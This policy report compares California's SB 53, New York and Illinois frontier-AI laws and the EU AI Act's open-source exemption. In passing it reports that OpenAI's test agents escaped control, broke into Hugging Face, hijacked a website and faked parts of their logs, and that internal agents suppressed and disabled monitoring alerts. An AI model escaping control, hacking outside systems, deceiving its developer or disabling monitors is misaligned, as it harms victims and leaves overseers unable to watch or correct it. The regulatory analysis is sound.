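Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither statement explains which part of the definition the break-in failed to meet, but most of the answer is clear from the facts.

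Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but none of the published accounts mentions an injury. Access to five datasets is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

The clause on models that deceive their developer is harder to rule out, because it does not require anyone to be hurt. The agents faked parts of their logs, which looks like deception of OpenAI. The clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but this test was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exception does not clearly apply.

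The state's conclusion therefore depends largely on whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, as the clause also requires. One could argue it did not, because the agents were pursuing a test score and did limited damage. A safety advocate could reply that hundreds of agents hid their activity and attacked an outside company, which is much of what a catastrophic loss of control would involve. SB 53 doesn't define "materially", and no court has had to interpret it in this case. Snow gave his answer before METR and Redwood Research published their findings.

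A later disclosure may fit the deception clause better. In early October, according to Boone, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were in everyday use rather than being tested, so the exception would not apply. OpenAI may have reported this to the state or decided that it did not have to. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public cannot find out by requesting the report.

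Lawmakers chose a narrow definition. The final amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), and so excluded most near misses.

The developer is also the first to decide whether an event is reportable. If OpenAI reads the definition narrowly, the state may never get the information it needs to disagree. State officials could form a view on the July break-in only because OpenAI had already announced it.

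### What Wiener and OpenAI wanted to change

Wiener blamed the veto of SB 1047. He told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the break-in, and that critics who had called the risks it addressed science fiction were wrong. The bill's definition of a safety incident supports him, since it included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Calvin argues that SB 1047 would also have let California start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control.

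It is less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Auditors might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, or missed them as OpenAI did. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which was designed to be updated as threats changed. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret it. Khanna would prefer federal regulation.

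OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major AI developer to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor advanced models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

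OpenAI proposed to define serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in without requiring an injury, and because of the word "could", it might also cover some failed attempts. But it would apparently not cover the agents' attack on OpenAI's own research systems, because it is limited to other organisations. It might also exclude the hijacking of the German website if no confidential information was at risk. Safety advocates would have reason to want both events reported, since a model that can take over its developer's systems may also be able to disable the tools that monitor it.

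OpenAI made its request less than six weeks before 30 September, Newsom's deadline for signing the year's bills according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In November, policy researchers were still advising California to make sure that developers reported enough about serious incidents, which suggests that lawmakers had not solved the problem.

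### What California's lawsuit rests on

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company on the 30th. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The front page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law that allows the state to act against a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. Both laws are older and more general than SB 53, which the front page does not cite.

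Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so breaking any policy that appeared in OpenAI's framework could also support a claim under SB 53.

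OpenAI disputes the criticism. Its spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The court has not yet decided the case.

The case shows that the state can sometimes enforce voluntary safety promises through consumer law. But under consumer law alone, a company that promises nothing gives the state fewer statements to challenge. SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and banning misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

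The penalties are small for a company of OpenAI's size. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, but it might instead count something else, such as misleading statements. OpenAI probably faces larger risks from Bonta's requests that it give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests models.

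The investigation has already revealed a total of more than 80 losses of control, a figure that neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's own reports had made public. But Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The total also doesn't show how serious each event was. Some of the roughly 50 undisclosed cases may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot check.

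According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the other known break-ins of 2026 either, including those involving Anthropic and Meta. These break-ins are therefore better evidence of the law's limits than of anyone breaking it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee and is responsible for overseeing the law. At the August hearing, seven months after it took effect, she said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

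### If a stranger had run an open-weight model

OpenAI both developed and ran the agents, so it had both the records and a possible duty to report. With an open-weight model, different people may hold the records and the duty. Suppose a stranger had downloaded the weights of a model from Alder, the hypothetical open-weight developer, and used rented computers to run hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face in the same way.

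| | What they would know | Whether SB 53 would require a report |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | That someone had attacked it, but perhaps not which model was involved | No |
| The company renting out the computers | Who had paid for them, but perhaps not which model ran on them | No |
| The stranger | Everything | No, unless the stranger was also a frontier developer |
| Alder | Nothing, unless someone told it | Only if it discovered the attack and the attack met the definition |

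The three parties most likely to know something would have no duty to report it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, notes that SB 53 places duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 also placed some on companies that provide computing power. Hugging Face could use the state's channel for reports from the public, but SB 53 wouldn't require it to. Even if Hugging Face did file a report, it might describe an ordinary cyberattack, because a victim can't easily tell which model an attacker used.

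Even if Hugging Face did identify the model and tell Alder, Alder probably wouldn't have to report the attack, because it did too little harm. The deception clause is the only part of SB 53's incident definition that can apply before anyone is harmed, but it wouldn't apply here because Alder would not be monitoring a stranger's copy. The same would be true of other downloaded copies.

Even under a broader definition, a developer could report an attack only after someone noticed it, worked out that an AI model was involved, identified the model and told the developer. Account records and logs help a closed-model company with most of these steps, but Alder has none for downloaded copies, and the stranger can delete the model and the logs after the attack.

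Having the records is not enough either, since OpenAI could monitor its agents and still, by its own account, learned of the attack from the victim. METR and Redwood Research could later count the agents and study what they had written only because OpenAI had kept records. In the open-weight case, investigators would first have to find the stranger's computers.

With public weights, other researchers could run Alder's model in a secure environment and see whether its agents tried to escape again. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with its unreleased model without OpenAI's permission. After an attack with an open-weight model, the public might therefore know less about what happened but more easily find out whether it could happen again.

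To close the reporting gap, lawmakers could require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to keep records of their customers and report suspected attacks by AI agents. This would help investigators, but openness advocates might object if the companies had to monitor which models their customers ran. Lawmakers could also ask victims of serious cyberattacks to report any evidence that AI agents took part. This would not restrict the release of weights, but victims would often have too little evidence to be sure an agent was involved.

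Wiener treats open models as largely impossible to recall. Explaining to Mission Local why he had not called for a complete pause in AI development, he said that countless open models were already free to download and manipulate, and that nobody fully understood how they behaved or what risks they posed. OpenAI's proposed amendment would do little about this, because it would require Alder to monitor its model during training and evaluation but not after a stranger had downloaded it.

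### How New York and Illinois compare

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

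The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in SB 53 and in New York's law as later amended, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The three laws therefore cover roughly the same companies. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might also fall below the reporting threshold in all three. Illinois adopted its law two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so its lawmakers could not have taken the case into account.

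| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties on the largest companies | Similar | Similar |
| Incident definition | Mostly limited to events that cause harm | Similar | Similar |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if urgent |
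| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Required every year for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duty to be able to shut models down | No | No | No |

New York and Illinois normally give companies much less time to report than California does. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* explains that reports there go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. This could help enforcement because the attorney general wouldn't have to wait for another office to pass on a warning. But the shorter deadlines apply only to events that meet the definition of a reportable incident.

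The largest difference is that Illinois requires independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that it is the first state to require large developers to undergo an audit every year. New York lawmakers included an audit requirement in an early version of the RAISE Act but removed it after fierce opposition, according to CSIS, much as California lawmakers did with SB 53. Both states now instead require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

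The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its own testing procedures. Developers usually offer the same models nationwide, so the published results could be useful to Californians too. Their usefulness will depend on what auditors are allowed to examine, because an audit with limits like those OpenAI set for METR and Redwood Research could miss the company's most important decisions.

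None of the three laws includes SB 1047's shutdown duty, and CSIS did not find it in a newer Michigan bill either. SB 53 and the New York law place duties only on developers, and the Illinois law appears to do the same. Under all three, the state would therefore probably not be informed if a stranger carried out an attack with downloaded weights.

### Advice for California and the federal threat to state laws

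In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, which gives advice on carrying out SB 53 and similar laws. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped lead the writing of the 2025 California report. The paper describes SB 53 as a critical first step that should produce evidence for later policies. It advises California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, to strengthen the system for evaluating models, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

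Some of the decisions the Carnegie team highlights may not need a new law, such as how state officials sort incident reports by urgency and how much detail they expect in a safety framework. Stricter expectations could make the published documents more useful, but the law still would not cover an event like the July break-in if its definition excludes such events. The Carnegie team has close ties to both regulators and companies. One of its writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

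Congress or the courts could still override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states whose rules the administration considers onerous. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law to replace the state rules it considers onerous, according to CSIS, but in September Mission Local reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the similar state laws could become a national standard in practice. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own, so a federal system could take over incident reporting while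 the rest of the law stays in force.

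## The EU AI Act: fewer documents owed by open-source models

SB 53 requires the same disclosures from large developers whether or not they publish a model's weights. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, lets developers release a model's components in place of some documents. A developer that publishes weights under a suitable licence has to give regulators and customers less paperwork, unless the model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

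These rules cover general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as one if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. That threshold is a thousandth of SB 53's and roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters. The Act sets no minimum revenue and applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, including by posting weights on a public website. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide from the Hugging Face community, also notes exemptions for models developed for research.

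### The four duties in Article 53

The official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires each developer to:

- keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, including the results, and give it to regulators on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt out of having their work mined for data;
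- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, following an official template.

Only the training summary has to be public. The technical documentation goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that enforces these rules. This documentation covers the model's architecture, data, computing power and energy use. Openness advocates want much of this information but do not get to see it.

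The first two duties no longer apply if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. Such a developer, if based outside the EU, also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

In its guidelines on these rules, the European Commission (2025) gives two reasons for the exemption: open models help research and innovation, and lawmakers decided that such releases "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness". The remaining duties apply because publishing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer respected copyright. EU lawmakers therefore accepted part of the critics' case against the Open Source AI Definition, that a model without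 its data is only partly transparent. But they asked only for a summary of the data, which is less than either side of that dispute wanted.

### When the exemption ends

A model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, and may argue that the model is not that capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

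Such a model loses the exemption even if its licence is fully open. Its developer must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Publishing the weights is a poor substitute for these duties, because weights contain no record of what the developer tested or what went wrong.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Closed model | Qualifying open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
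|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Required | Not required | Required |
| Information for builders | Companies that build on the model | Required | Not required | Required |
| Copyright policy | No set audience | Required | Required | Required |
| Training summary | The public | Required | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment and reduction | AI Office | Not required | Not required | Required |
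| Serious incident reports | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not required | Not required | Required |

People who modify someone else's model take on duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot foresee how such a large change will affect the risk. This implies that the original developer should consider smaller changes. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals is a very small change, so Alder, the hypothetical open-weight developer whose model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, would have good reason to include hostile fine-tuning in its risk assessment.

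### What counts as open source in the EU

Under the guidelines, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get an extra licence. A developer may sell optional support or a premium version, but may not make the model free for academics and charge businesses, or offer it only on its own website alongside paid advertisements.

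The Commission accepts more safety restrictions on open-source models than the Open Source Initiative does. It allows licence terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. A developer may also verify users' identities before letting them download a model. In 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wanted California to accept these kinds of restrictions.

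OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b appears to qualify. Its Apache 2.0 licence grants all the necessary rights, and the accompanying usage policy is acceptable if it meets the test for safety terms. The weights are free, and OpenAI has published the model's architecture and a description of its capabilities. The reported chip-hours imply at most about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold. But the margin is narrow, and the EU also counts computing power used to produce synthetic training data, which the chip-hours may not include.

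If gpt-oss qualifies, OpenAI can withhold its technical documentation from the AI Office, even though it released neither the training data nor the training code. OpenAI must still publish a training summary. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, lists gpt-oss among the models that need a summary but for which the lab could find none.

Llama 3.2 does not qualify for the open-source exemption, so Meta must provide the full set of documents for the versions it offers in the EU. Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, which is one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying condition. The licence also bans using the model to help plan deadly activities, but that might be allowed as a safety term. Because the model was on the market before August 2025, Meta has until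 August 2027 to comply.

Meta does not give people and companies based in the EU rights to the versions of Llama 3.2 that handle images. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider. That company would have to provide documents about training it had no part in.

### The Code of Practice

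The Act states its duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out detailed steps for meeting them. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls it a voluntary compliance mechanism. The Code has three chapters, and most of the information that providers produce under them does not reach the public.

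| Chapter | What regulators or builders receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A standard form describing the model, with some parts for the AI Office and others for builders | Nothing required, though the Code encourages publication |
| Copyright | Evidence of the policy, if the AI Office asks | A contact point for complaints; the Code encourages a published summary of the policy |
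| Safety and Security (systemic risk only) | The full safety framework, a risk report on each model and incident reports | Summaries of the framework and risk reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

The published training summary is a duty under the Act itself and has its own template, outside the Code.

Most of the information required under SB 53 goes to the public, whereas in the EU the regulator can see much more than the public does. CSIS also finds that the EU covers more kinds of risk, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any current US state law.

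Like the Act, the Code requires less paperwork for open models. Its transparency chapter does not apply to exempt open-source models. For models with systemic risk, the safety chapter requires developers to give some independent researchers free access after release, and posting the weights publicly is one accepted way to do so. Developers must also promise not to retaliate against those researchers for good-faith testing, a safe harbour that SB 53 does not contain.

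The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It also included several developers known for open-weight models, among them Mistral, IBM, Germany's Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Pleias. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

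Companies that refuse to sign the Code still have to obey the Act. The European Commission expects them to show how they comply in other ways, such as by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories may get lower fines if they break the rules. The split between Mistral and Meta suggests that releasing weights does not by itself lead a company to oppose safety disclosure.

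### What weights can and cannot replace

A company that builds a product on an exempt model loses fairly little. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the model's capabilities, limitations, input and output formats, and the tools needed to integrate it. The company can also test the model on its own data, fine-tune it, and keep using it if the developer goes out of business. It mainly loses the right to know where the training data came from and how the developer selected it. A hospital choosing a model for medical records might care a great deal about this, and the public summary contains only part of that information.

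The regulator loses more, because it has no ready-made record of how the developer trained the model, which tests the developer ran or what the results were. If a foreign developer has no representative, the regulator may not even have an EU address to write to. It can still download an exempt model and test it without asking anyone, much as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Officials can also ask the developer questions, because the exemption does not remove the duty to cooperate with the Commission, but the developer may not have kept the records needed to answer them.

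The exemption is most awkward near the systemic-risk threshold. Whether a model is exempt depends on how much computing power its developer used, but an exempt developer doesn't have to document that figure for the AI Office. Outsiders can estimate that figure for gpt-oss because OpenAI published its chip-hours, but they can't estimate it for Kimi K3 from what Moonshot announced. A developer that miscalculates or lies about its total could skip both the documents and the notification that would alert the regulator.

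The Commission can also designate a model based on its abilities, whatever the total. Kimi K3, which scored close to the leading closed models, would be a strong candidate for designation if its developer had not already notified the AI Office. Officials can measure abilities from public weights, so open release helps them decide when an open model's developer should owe more documents.

In 2025 Özcan and colleagues warned that the Act could create a two-tier system, with rigorous scrutiny for closed models and minimal oversight for equally capable open-weight models. As written, the systemic-risk rule prevents this for the most advanced models, but the Act deliberately creates two tiers below the rule's threshold.

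### What the training summaries contain

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) appeared nine days before the duty took effect. Developers use the template to describe the kinds and amounts of training data, name major public datasets, and give information about their crawlers and the websites they collected text from. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the template as a common minimum that requires less detail about licensed data. Developers must post the summary on their website and wherever they publicly distribute the model, no later than the day they place the model on the EU market.

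Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 in early August, just after fines became possible. The lab has since raised its running tally to 80 and believes another 46 models still need a summary. The prospect of fines seems to have helped, though some of the increase comes from new models.

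The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness to people, such as authors, who want to exercise their rights.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | Public | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | Public | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | Public | B+ | B+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Private | C+ | D+ |
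| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | Public | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Private | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Public | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Public | D | F |

The best and worst grades both went to models with public weights. Whether a developer publishes a model is evidently a poor predictor of how well it will describe the data, which is why the Commission keeps this duty in place.

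In August, AIAL found most summaries too vague to act on. Many developers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated versions they had used. The template asks which domains a developer crawled, but no developer had listed specific websites. Some did not name their crawlers, so website owners could not block them. Others used phrases such as "may use" when describing how they filtered illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether they filtered it. Several summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI kept its summary on a general help page about the Act rather than with the model's documentation.

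At that time, the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have since published theirs, but the lab still lists none for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Better answers would not satisfy every critic. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the EU's summary and California's AB 2013 reveal something about a dataset's composition while hiding the practices, standards and reasons behind it. An author might learn that a model was trained on web text up to a certain date, but not why the developer kept one website and discarded another.

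### Open-washing and the burden on small projects

In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), written as the Act was nearing adoption, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse criticised the exemption as an incentive for open-washing. They surveyed more than 45 systems and found that many supposedly open ones released their weights at most, and that their developers avoided scrutiny by withholding information about training data. They proposed assessing openness by degrees across many features rather than judging it by a single one, such as the licence.

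Under the guidelines, a company cannot get the exemption with a licence like Llama's, whatever it calls the model. But the Act's test still depends on the licence, the weights and some basic information, so a company can pass it while keeping its training data and code private. Ai2 gets no additional benefit from the exemption for releasing everything else along with its weights.

Supporters of the exemption worried about who would have to write the documents. In 2023, during negotiations over the Act, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, GitHub and other groups argued in a joint paper that its requirements should be proportionate, because rules designed for large companies would disadvantage open and collaborative projects. A volunteer group has no compliance department, and its contributors may live in several countries with nobody clearly in charge.

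Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France wrote some of the best training summaries, though all three have far less money than OpenAI or Microsoft. This suggests that projects that already publish or carefully document their data can fill in a template without much trouble. Technical documentation takes more work, because it has to cover testing, computing power and energy, and has to be kept up to date. Their success with the summaries therefore does not prove that they could manage all of it.

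The supporters' argument about burdens rests partly on the developers being small, but the exemption applies to developers of any size. OpenAI gets the same relief for gpt-oss as a group of volunteers would for their own model. Exempting only small developers, or requiring large companies to also release their data and code to qualify, would fit the supporters' reasoning better and give companies less to gain from open-washing.

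### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

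A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed other parts of the Act. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products now start in August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The amendment did not delay enforcement against general-purpose models, and the consolidated text marks no changes to Article 53.

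The AI Office has few staff for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, which could bring in information its own staff would miss.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies, including some that had published no training summary, had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe their security, the access they give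 to outside testers, what they do with those testers' advice, and how they monitor use after release. Safety advocates have asked for much of this information, but the public may never read the answers because the Commission must protect the trade secrets and other confidential information in them.

Two of the requests concern incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

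The EU's definition of a serious incident suits these cases better than California's does. The guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, even if no one is hurt, and the Code gives signatories five days to report them. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, whereas California concluded that SB 53 required no report. The notification may have come late. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

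Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely reason is that the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and one of the models OpenAI was testing was unreleased. Under the guidelines, a model used internally counts as on the market only if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights, and a hacking test may not meet either condition.

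In September a Commission spokesman said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could comply for a closed model like Astra by switching off access in Europe. The Commission could order Moonshot to stop offering Kimi K3's weights in Europe, but people who had already downloaded them would keep their copies.
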